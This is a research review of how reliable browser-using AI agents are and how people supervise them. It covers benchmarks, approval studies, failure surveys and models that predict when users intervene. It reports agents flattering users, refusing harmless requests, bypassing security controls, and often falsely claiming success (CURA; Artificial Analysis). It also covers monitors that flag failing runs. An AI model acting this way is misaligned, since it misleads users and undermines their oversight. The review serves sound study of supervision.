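The answer depends heavily on the task. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The score includes partial credit, so the models did not necessarily complete 98% of the tasks flawlessly. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line.

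One of those models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer computer tasks that each took it about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A user who trusted the model as much as its spreadsheet record justified would therefore trust it too much on longer tasks.

Live websites add further difficulties. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from before April 2026 on 153 everyday tasks such as purchases, bookings and job applications, blocking the final submission so that nothing was bought or sent. The best model completed 33.3% of the tasks. Newer models have done better, but the kinds of failure are still instructive. Websites often blocked the agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped before the last step. Dana would usually notice such failures without watching closely, because she would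 have no tickets.

An agent's record on a website may also be a poor guide to how it will do when something on the site goes wrong. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of websites, once normally and once after a small change, such as a temporary server error or a misleading label. The six main agents' pass rate fell by 22.9 percentage points after the changes. On average, each agent failed about half of the tasks it had passed on the normal site. These agents were built on models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, that newer ones have since overtaken. When people did 140 of the tasks themselves, their first-attempt pass rate fell by only 10 points.

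Dana could try to learn how reliable the agent is from the errands she gives it, but she would need a great many. Suppose she gives it 20 and all succeed.

| If the agent's true failure rate is | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |

Twenty successes nearly rule out the worst agent but barely help her distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% one. The calculation also assumes that the errands are alike and that she notices every failure.

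*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail when it tries the same task again, partly because the request is ambiguous and partly because the agent behaves differently from run to run. Some mistakes are more predictable. For four of the models Artificial Analysis tested, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong every time. Dana therefore has good reason to keep checking dates after one wrong booking.

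Agents that fail about equally often can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because its errors were easier to pick out in advance, so reviewers spent less time on work that was already correct.

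### What share of right and wrong actions do people stop?

A few studies measured how people responded both when an agent was right and when it was wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the most useful new figures. In it, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it asked to send contained rows copied from the original invoices.

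Each group of 20 people saw a different approval screen. People approved 55% of the unsafe actions when they saw the usual prompt with a short description of the action, 32.5% when they saw a full log that also restated the user's restriction, and 24.2% when the screen combined the same facts into a statement of the action's consequences. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

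The table compares two of these screens with results from two other studies. The last column shows what would happen if only one action in 100 were wrong and people kept stopping the same shares.

| What people reviewed | Wrong in the study | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Mistaken refusals in the study | Mistaken refusals if 1 in 100 were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions, usual prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% | 16% | 95% |
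| Agent actions, consequence screen | 50% | 76% | 14% | 16% | 95% |
| Simulated assistant's actions, each needing approval (Yan) | 39% | 60% | 6% | 13% | 91% |
| Web agent's answers, plain trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 50% | 54% | 8% | 13% | 94% |

With ordinary displays, people stopped roughly half of the wrong actions or answers and fewer than one in ten of the right ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, and it is encouraging that the results were similar across such different tasks. But these studies contained far more errors than people would see with a good agent. At realistic error rates, nearly every intervention would be a false alarm, and people would probably not keep intervening at the same rate.

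In Anthropic's test with planted commands, each paid developer faced only one clearly dangerous command in a session, and 13.6% refused it. We would expect this if people relax when danger is rare, but the developers also had different tasks and incentives from the 80 volunteers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The consequence screen shows why it helps to measure both shares. Compared with the usual prompt, it led people to refuse 37 more of the 120 unsafe actions and 7 more of the 120 safe ones. If it had only made people more suspicious in general, the two increases would have been much closer.

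None of these studies varied the error rate, so they can't show whether people adjust to it. They do show that people's reliance on an agent can change even when its reliability stays the same. Yan's simulated assistant behaved identically for everyone, but people approved more of its unrequested actions under some permission designs than others. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful with familiar prompts. This may have come from habit or fatigue, so it isn't evidence of how often the agent was right.

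### The failures people notice and remember

People can adjust to an agent's failures only if they notice and remember them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures in which an agent did a delegated task in a way its user hadn't expected or wanted. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, found 4,367 that described such a failure, and sorted these into 23 types, from flattering the user to bypassing a security control. They used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common they are, because many of the posts were about coding agents and people mostly post about unusual or annoying experiences.

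The researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 to estimate how common five types of failure are. Nearly half worked in software engineering, though 74% used agents to search the web and 55% used them for administrative tasks. Each person read about each type of failure and said whether they had experienced it.

| Type of failure | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 15 of 17 |
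| Excessive flattery or apology | 13 of 16 |
| Sounding more certain than it should | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Appearing to succeed while missing the real goal | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

These figures count people who had ever experienced a failure, so they don't show how often an agent fails. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. An agent may bypass a security control where the user can't see it, while flattery appears in the chat. The low figures near the bottom of the table could therefore mean that those failures are rare, hard to see, or both.

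Participants also rated how serious each of the 23 types of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other). If the ratings are accurate, people are more likely to miss serious failures than minor ones, and their trust in the agent will depend mainly on the minor ones.

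But Mittal and colleagues only asked people how noticeable failures were, and didn't plant any to see who caught them. Part of the correlation may also come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible, so a type of failure that few had experienced would tend to look both more severe and harder to notice, even if it were neither. It is quite plausible that serious failures are harder to notice, but this survey is weak evidence for it.

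Before showing participants any examples, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and together they covered 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it. Across the types, how often people recalled a failure was essentially unrelated to how many had experienced it. If people judge an agent by the failures that come to mind, they are relying on a small and unrepresentative sample.

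People's responses varied with the kind of failure they had in mind. When an agent had misreported its work, they tended to say they would check the work themselves, and when it had overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict its permissions. Changing the instructions was the most common remedy overall, at 36% of the longer-term measures people described. One participant had discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redone the work, and started reviewing changes before saving them instead of trusting the agent's summary. This person called the failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate such work again.

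In general, people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate afterwards than those who had only imagined it, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. They may have found the failure manageable. People who had a really bad experience may also have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of a survey of frequent users.

The failures people need to watch for may also change. On Reddit, the share of reported failures in which the agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months, while reports of agents wasting time and money or stopping too early made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and users gave them larger tasks. People who learned to supervise the agents of early 2025 could therefore be watching for the wrong failures a year later.

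### What the agent's own report is worth

Many users rely on the agent to tell them whether it succeeded. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested how informative such reports are with an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus. On 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, the agent averaged 82.9, above the human reference score of 72.4. It did not fully complete 71 of the tasks, and it never reported that it had failed. It claimed success on 64 of them, ran out of steps on six, and was stopped by a content filter on the last.

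These claims of success were almost no evidence that the agent had succeeded. It succeeded in 80.3% of all runs and in 80.7% of the runs where it claimed success. It also succeeded in 23 of the 30 runs where it made no such claim. A user who believed every claim and treated every other run as a failure would estimate the failure rate at 8%, when it was actually 20%.

The agent's reasoning while it worked was more informative than its final message. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and then reported that it was done. Remarks about being stuck or needing another approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. So 31% of the runs with such a remark failed, compared with 7% of the runs without one. Failed runs were also much longer, which gave the agent more opportunities to make these remarks. Few people want to read that much reasoning,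 however.

Software could monitor the agent for users. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that tracks the agent's reasoning, actions and screen. At one setting, it caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. Over the 361 tasks, that would mean about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones. If the agent failed only 5% of the time and the alarm worked equally well, three quarters of the alarms would be false. An automatic alarm therefore has the same problem as a human reviewer when failures are rare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves open where to set an alarm's threshold, since false alarms erode users' trust and missed failures let harmful actions through.

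The newest models still falsely report success. Artificial Analysis counted 400 attempts at browser office work in which the agent finished but lost points. In 349 of them (87%), the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Many of the lost points came from values that the agent had misread on the screen, which it would have had no reason to mention if it took them to be correct.

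Sometimes the website misleads the agent. In one group of tests by Yin and colleagues, the site responded as if it had saved a change when it hadn't, and the six main agents failed 70% of these runs. An agent or a person could have discovered the problem by reloading the information, but a person who only watched the screen would have seen the same sign of success as the agent. Across all the altered websites, in 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished even though a required change was missing.

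If people take an agent's reports at face value, their trust will depend on how often it reports success. That rate can stay close to 100% whether the agent fails on one task in 50 or one in five.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have both varied how often a browsing agent fails and measured what shares of its correct and incorrect actions people stop. Without one, we can't tell whether people who leave a good agent alone have recognized that it is good, or would have left a bad one alone too.

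The closest evidence for browsers is the CowPilot test, in which three of the tool's own developers stepped in more often, and did more of the work themselves, with a weak model than with a stronger one. We would expect this if people adjusted their supervision to how often the agent fails, but a reviewer who never adjusted would also step in more often with the weaker model, because it makes more mistakes. The researchers didn't report how many correct steps people rejected.

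Some experiments outside browsing control how often the AI is wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) fixes an AI's accuracy in three tasks and examines what people come to believe about the AI and whether they rely on its output. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies how many errors people see and whether the errors are on easy or hard tasks, then measures how much people want to use the AI. These designs can show whether people delegate work to an AI when they should. Supervising an agent also requires noticing individual mistakes, because someone may be right to delegate a ticket purchase and still approve an order with the wrong date.

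The second of these papers also cites earlier work in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. People could therefore trust two agents differently even if both fail equally often. Dana might lose more trust in an agent that misreads a calendar, a task she finds trivial, than in one that miscalculates a complicated discount.

Part of the reason for the gap may be the time required. A reviewer would have to check 400 results to find 20 errors from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. At five minutes each, about as long as people took in the studies of traces, this would take 33 hours. Several of these studies made half the results wrong, which produces 20 errors in only 40 results, but their participants were then supervising a far worse agent than the ones people now use.

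## Can an agent learn when a person would want to step in?

People are poor at watching for rare mistakes, so several research groups have tried to make the agent recognize when it needs a person. Models can already predict some human interventions. But people often don't step in when they should, and a model that predicted their behavior perfectly would predict no intervention at those moments.

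### Predicting interventions step by step

Huq and colleagues trained models to predict when a user will intervene, using CowCorpus, their recordings of 20 people sharing web tasks with an agent. Before each of the agent's actions, the model reads the history of the task, a screenshot, a text outline of the page's buttons and fields, and a description of the action the agent is about to take. It then answers either "ask the user" or "continue". If the user has requested Saturday tickets and the agent is about to click Sunday, a good model would answer "ask the user".

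The researchers trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251, leaving out the hands-off users, who had never intervened. They kept all the steps from each run of a task in either the training set or the test set, but the same person or assigned task could appear in both. The test therefore doesn't show how well a model would predict a new user on a new task.

### Why accuracy misleads

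People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, so a model that always answers "continue" is right 85.3% of the time. The best of the trained models, a version of Google's Gemma 27B, also scored 85.3%. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
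| Always asks | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 187 | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

F1 is a better measure because it ignores the many steps at which both the model and the user did nothing. It combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of interventions it predicts:

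F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The trained Gemma raised 16 alarms, of which 8 were correct (a precision of 0.5), and predicted 8 of the 37 interventions (a recall of 0.216), for an F1 of 0.302 out of 1. Its accuracy equals the silent model's because its eight false alarms offset its eight correct ones.

Gemma did learn something, since an agent that asked at 16 random steps would have predicted only about two of the interventions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that the researchers hadn't trained for the task, had a slightly higher F1. It predicted far more interventions but also raised 74 false alarms. Which model is better depends on how annoying a needless question is and how much damage is done when the agent fails to ask a needed one, and F1 doesn't measure either.

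According to the paper's abstract, training improved prediction accuracy by "61.4–63.4%". These are percentage points, measured against untrained models that did very badly. Untrained Gemma asked at nearly every step, so a rule of never asking would also have improved on it by 61.4 points.

Huq and colleagues also trained a separate version of a smaller model for each of the other three types of user. For two of these types, the version trained on that type did best. For the takeover users, who had provided very few examples, the version trained on hands-on users did better than the one trained on takeover users.

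### Scoring the timing

Huq and colleagues devised the Perfect Timing Score because accuracy and F1 don't distinguish an alarm one step early from one ten steps early. A run starts with 1 point if the model raises an alarm at the step where the user intervened, and 0 if it doesn't. Each false alarm before that step subtracts 0.2 × *d*² points, where *d* is how many steps early it came. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is divided by σ(1), about 0.73, so that a perfect prediction scores 1.

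Suppose Dana would step in at the fifth step. The formula in the paper gives these scores:

| Steps at which the model raises an alarm | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.94 |
| None | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.42 |

The paper's scoring formula doesn't match its reported results. A model that never raises an alarm has 0 points, so the formula gives it a score of σ(0) ÷ σ(1), which is 0.5 ÷ 0.73, or 0.68. The paper instead reports a score of 0 for that model, and the highest score in its main comparison is only 0.303, for the trained Gemma. If the formula were correct, a model that never asks would beat every other model tested. The researchers probably applied an extra rule for silence that they left out of the formula, but until that rule is known, the score is a weak basis for ranking models.

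Even with a corrected formula, the exact step at which a person intervenes may be the wrong thing to predict. *Q-OIL* (2026), which studied learning from human interventions outside web browsing, found that people tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed, rather than in response to a single bad action. If Dana's agent clicks Sunday at step three and she reacts at step five, a model that raises an alarm at step three catches the mistake before she does but gets a lower score for being two steps early.

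*FLUID* (2026), which concerns AI guidance for people doing tasks themselves, takes a more sensible approach. It gives each intervention a window that opens at the first sign of need and closes when help would no longer be useful. Dana's window would open when the agent is about to click Sunday and close when it pays for the tickets. An alarm during that window could keep her from getting the wrong tickets, though an earlier one would save more work.

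### Do people prefer an agent that uses the predictions?

Huq and colleagues built the predictor into a browser extension called PlowPilot. Its predecessor, CowPilot, let users review every step, whereas PlowPilot prompts them for help only when the model predicts they will intervene. They invited the 20 original participants back, and four returned. Each again did ten set tasks and ten of their own, this time with the predictor for their type of user.

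Average ratings on six questions about things such as effort, control and speed were 26.5% higher than for CowPilot. For example, when asked whether they finished faster with the agent than without it, participants gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot.

These figures are weak evidence that the predictions helped. The researchers compared new ratings with earlier ones of CowPilot, rather than randomly assigning people to the two extensions. The people who returned for the second study may have been those who liked the first, and they had already had practice. With only four people, part of the gain could also be due to chance.

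Even if PlowPilot is more pleasant to use, that may be because it interrupts less. The trained models predicted fewer than a quarter of the interventions in the test data. To find out whether the timing of its questions matters, researchers could compare PlowPilot with an agent that asks equally often but at random times. They would also have to count uncorrected mistakes, because users may well enjoy an agent that leaves them alone even when it gets the task wrong.

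### Pausing for choices the user doesn't know about

Another approach is to look for decisions the user should make, whether or not she would have noticed them. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for blind and low-vision people, who can't easily follow an agent's clicks on a screen.

Researchers first had four blind and low-vision people use a GPT-4-based agent for a week of everyday web tasks. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open, such as the travel date or which of several equally suitable products to choose. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavors. The researchers went through a sample of these tasks with the participants and found that in 95% of cases, the participants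 hadn't realized there was a choice.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built on GPT-4o, checks for such choices at every step. It looks, for example, at whether several products match the request. When it finds a choice, it gathers details until it has enough to describe the options, then pauses and shows the user a short form to fill in. Gathering details first matters because an agent asked for the cheapest water has to sort the products by price before it can discover a tie.

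On 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae paused at the right step somewhat more reliably than OpenAI's Operator (F1 of 64.4% vs. 59.0%). Morae succeeded on more of the tasks that needed a pause (65.6% vs. 50.8%) but fewer of those that didn't (44.8% vs. 55.5%), so overall success was almost the same. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early.

Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae was built on. The nine tasks involved a shop, a calendar and a document editor.

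| Average per person | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Completion time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. This is better evidence than the PlowPilot ratings, because everyone used all three agents in a varied order and the researchers measured what people achieved. But Morae also had sounds for each action and controls that worked with screen readers, while Operator showed its browser as a stream of images that screen readers couldn't read. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the pauses. One participant wanted users to control how often the agent pauses.

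A sighted person might or might not have noticed the other flavors. In the dark-pattern study by Tang and colleagues, several people supervising Operator looked only at the product it had selected. An agent trained on their interventions would not have learned to mention the alternatives.

### Can the agent use what it hears?

Asking at the right time helps only if the agent acts on the answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested six models, all since surpassed by newer ones, on 165 tasks on copies of websites. Partway through each task, a simulated user added a missing detail, corrected a mistake or dropped a requirement. The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent never received the message but still had to meet the final request. The table shows success rates for the best and weakest models, calculated from the published counts.

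| What the user did | Claude Opus 4.5, with message | Without | Mistral Large 3, with message | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a detail | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
| Corrected a mistake | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Dropped a requirement | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Opus 4.5 clearly used the messages, but it still failed almost half the time. The interruption didn't necessarily cause these failures. The agent might have failed just as often with the full request from the start, and the comparison doesn't test this because it only measures how much the messages helped.

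In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. An agent may acknowledge a correction and still make this mistake. Dana, for example, could write "Saturday, not Sunday" and get a polite reply while the page still had Sunday selected.

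The paper also concludes that large models cope well with late interruptions, while smaller models do worse the later the interruption comes. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on all five websites for three of the four interruption times, and one row for Mistral is identical to one for Qwen. Some of these matches are almost certainly copying errors, so the finding needs rechecking.

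Real interruptions would probably be harder to handle. A language model wrote the messages, the researchers made sure each was clear, concise and necessary, and the simulated user delivered them at a set point in the run. A real person might write "no, the other one", or notice the mistake only after the agent has paid.

### When people do step in and when they should

The main objection to training an agent on people's interventions is that it would learn to miss the errors they miss. CowCorpus records whether the user took control, not whether the agent was wrong, so a step with an error the user missed is labeled as one where the agent should continue. In the studies of approvals and answers compared earlier, people stopped only about half of the errors, so an agent that predicted their interventions perfectly would not ask about the other half. It would also learn to ask at moments when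 people stepped in out of impatience, which would make it even slower.

This objection is strongest when the model learns from one person. With data from many people, a model could learn that 30% of users object to a certain kind of mistake, and a designer could have the agent ask the user whenever the chance of an objection is above 10%. That would protect the 70% who would have missed the mistake. But this approach doesn't help with tricks that nearly everyone misses, such as the altered privacy policy that 38 of 39 people accepted in the experiment by Chen, Ma and colleagues.

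Interventions are also the best available evidence for some purposes, such as learning a person's preferences. No expert can tell which brand of toothpaste Dana likes, but she reveals it when she stops the agent from buying a different one. Interventions are much less useful for teaching an agent about errors, because someone else may know better than Dana whether an error occurred.

To train an agent on when people should step in, researchers would need to know whether each action was wrong or a matter of the user's taste, and whether the agent could have settled the question without asking her. They would also need to decide how much harm justifies an interruption. People disagree about when to step in if the question is too general. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators mark where someone should have interrupted a coding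 agent during a run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and all three never marked the same one. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator had at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

This was a single run, but agreement was higher in Morae, at 0.82 on a similar scale. Peng and colleagues asked their two annotators a more concrete question, whether a request was ambiguous and needed the user's input. It is easier to agree on a concrete fact, such as three bottles of water costing the same, than on whether an agent seems to be in trouble.

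Researchers can also design tasks so that they know in advance when an agent should ask for help. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks, so that an agent was unlikely to succeed without asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in phone agents. The best one asked for just 44.3% of the information that only the user could provide.

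Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model by rewarding questions that uncovered a missing fact and penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones. It got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model had apparently learned a fairly general way to recognize missing information. However, another language model answered the questions in place of a person, and every task had something missing, so the results don't show whether the agent would avoid asking Dana questions when her request was already clear.

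For serious actions, a designer can decide in advance that the user must be involved. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with one action for asking a question when the request is unclear and another for handing over control at steps such as payments and deletions, where only the user has the right to accept the consequences. Its developers used annotated examples to teach it when to use each.

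Matters of taste are harder to label because only the user can say what she would have wanted, and she may not know what she missed. Researchers could show her the options afterwards, as Peng and colleagues did in their interviews, and ask whether she would have wanted the agent to pause. That takes far longer than recording clicks, and once she has seen a better option, she may overestimate how much she would have wanted the interruption.
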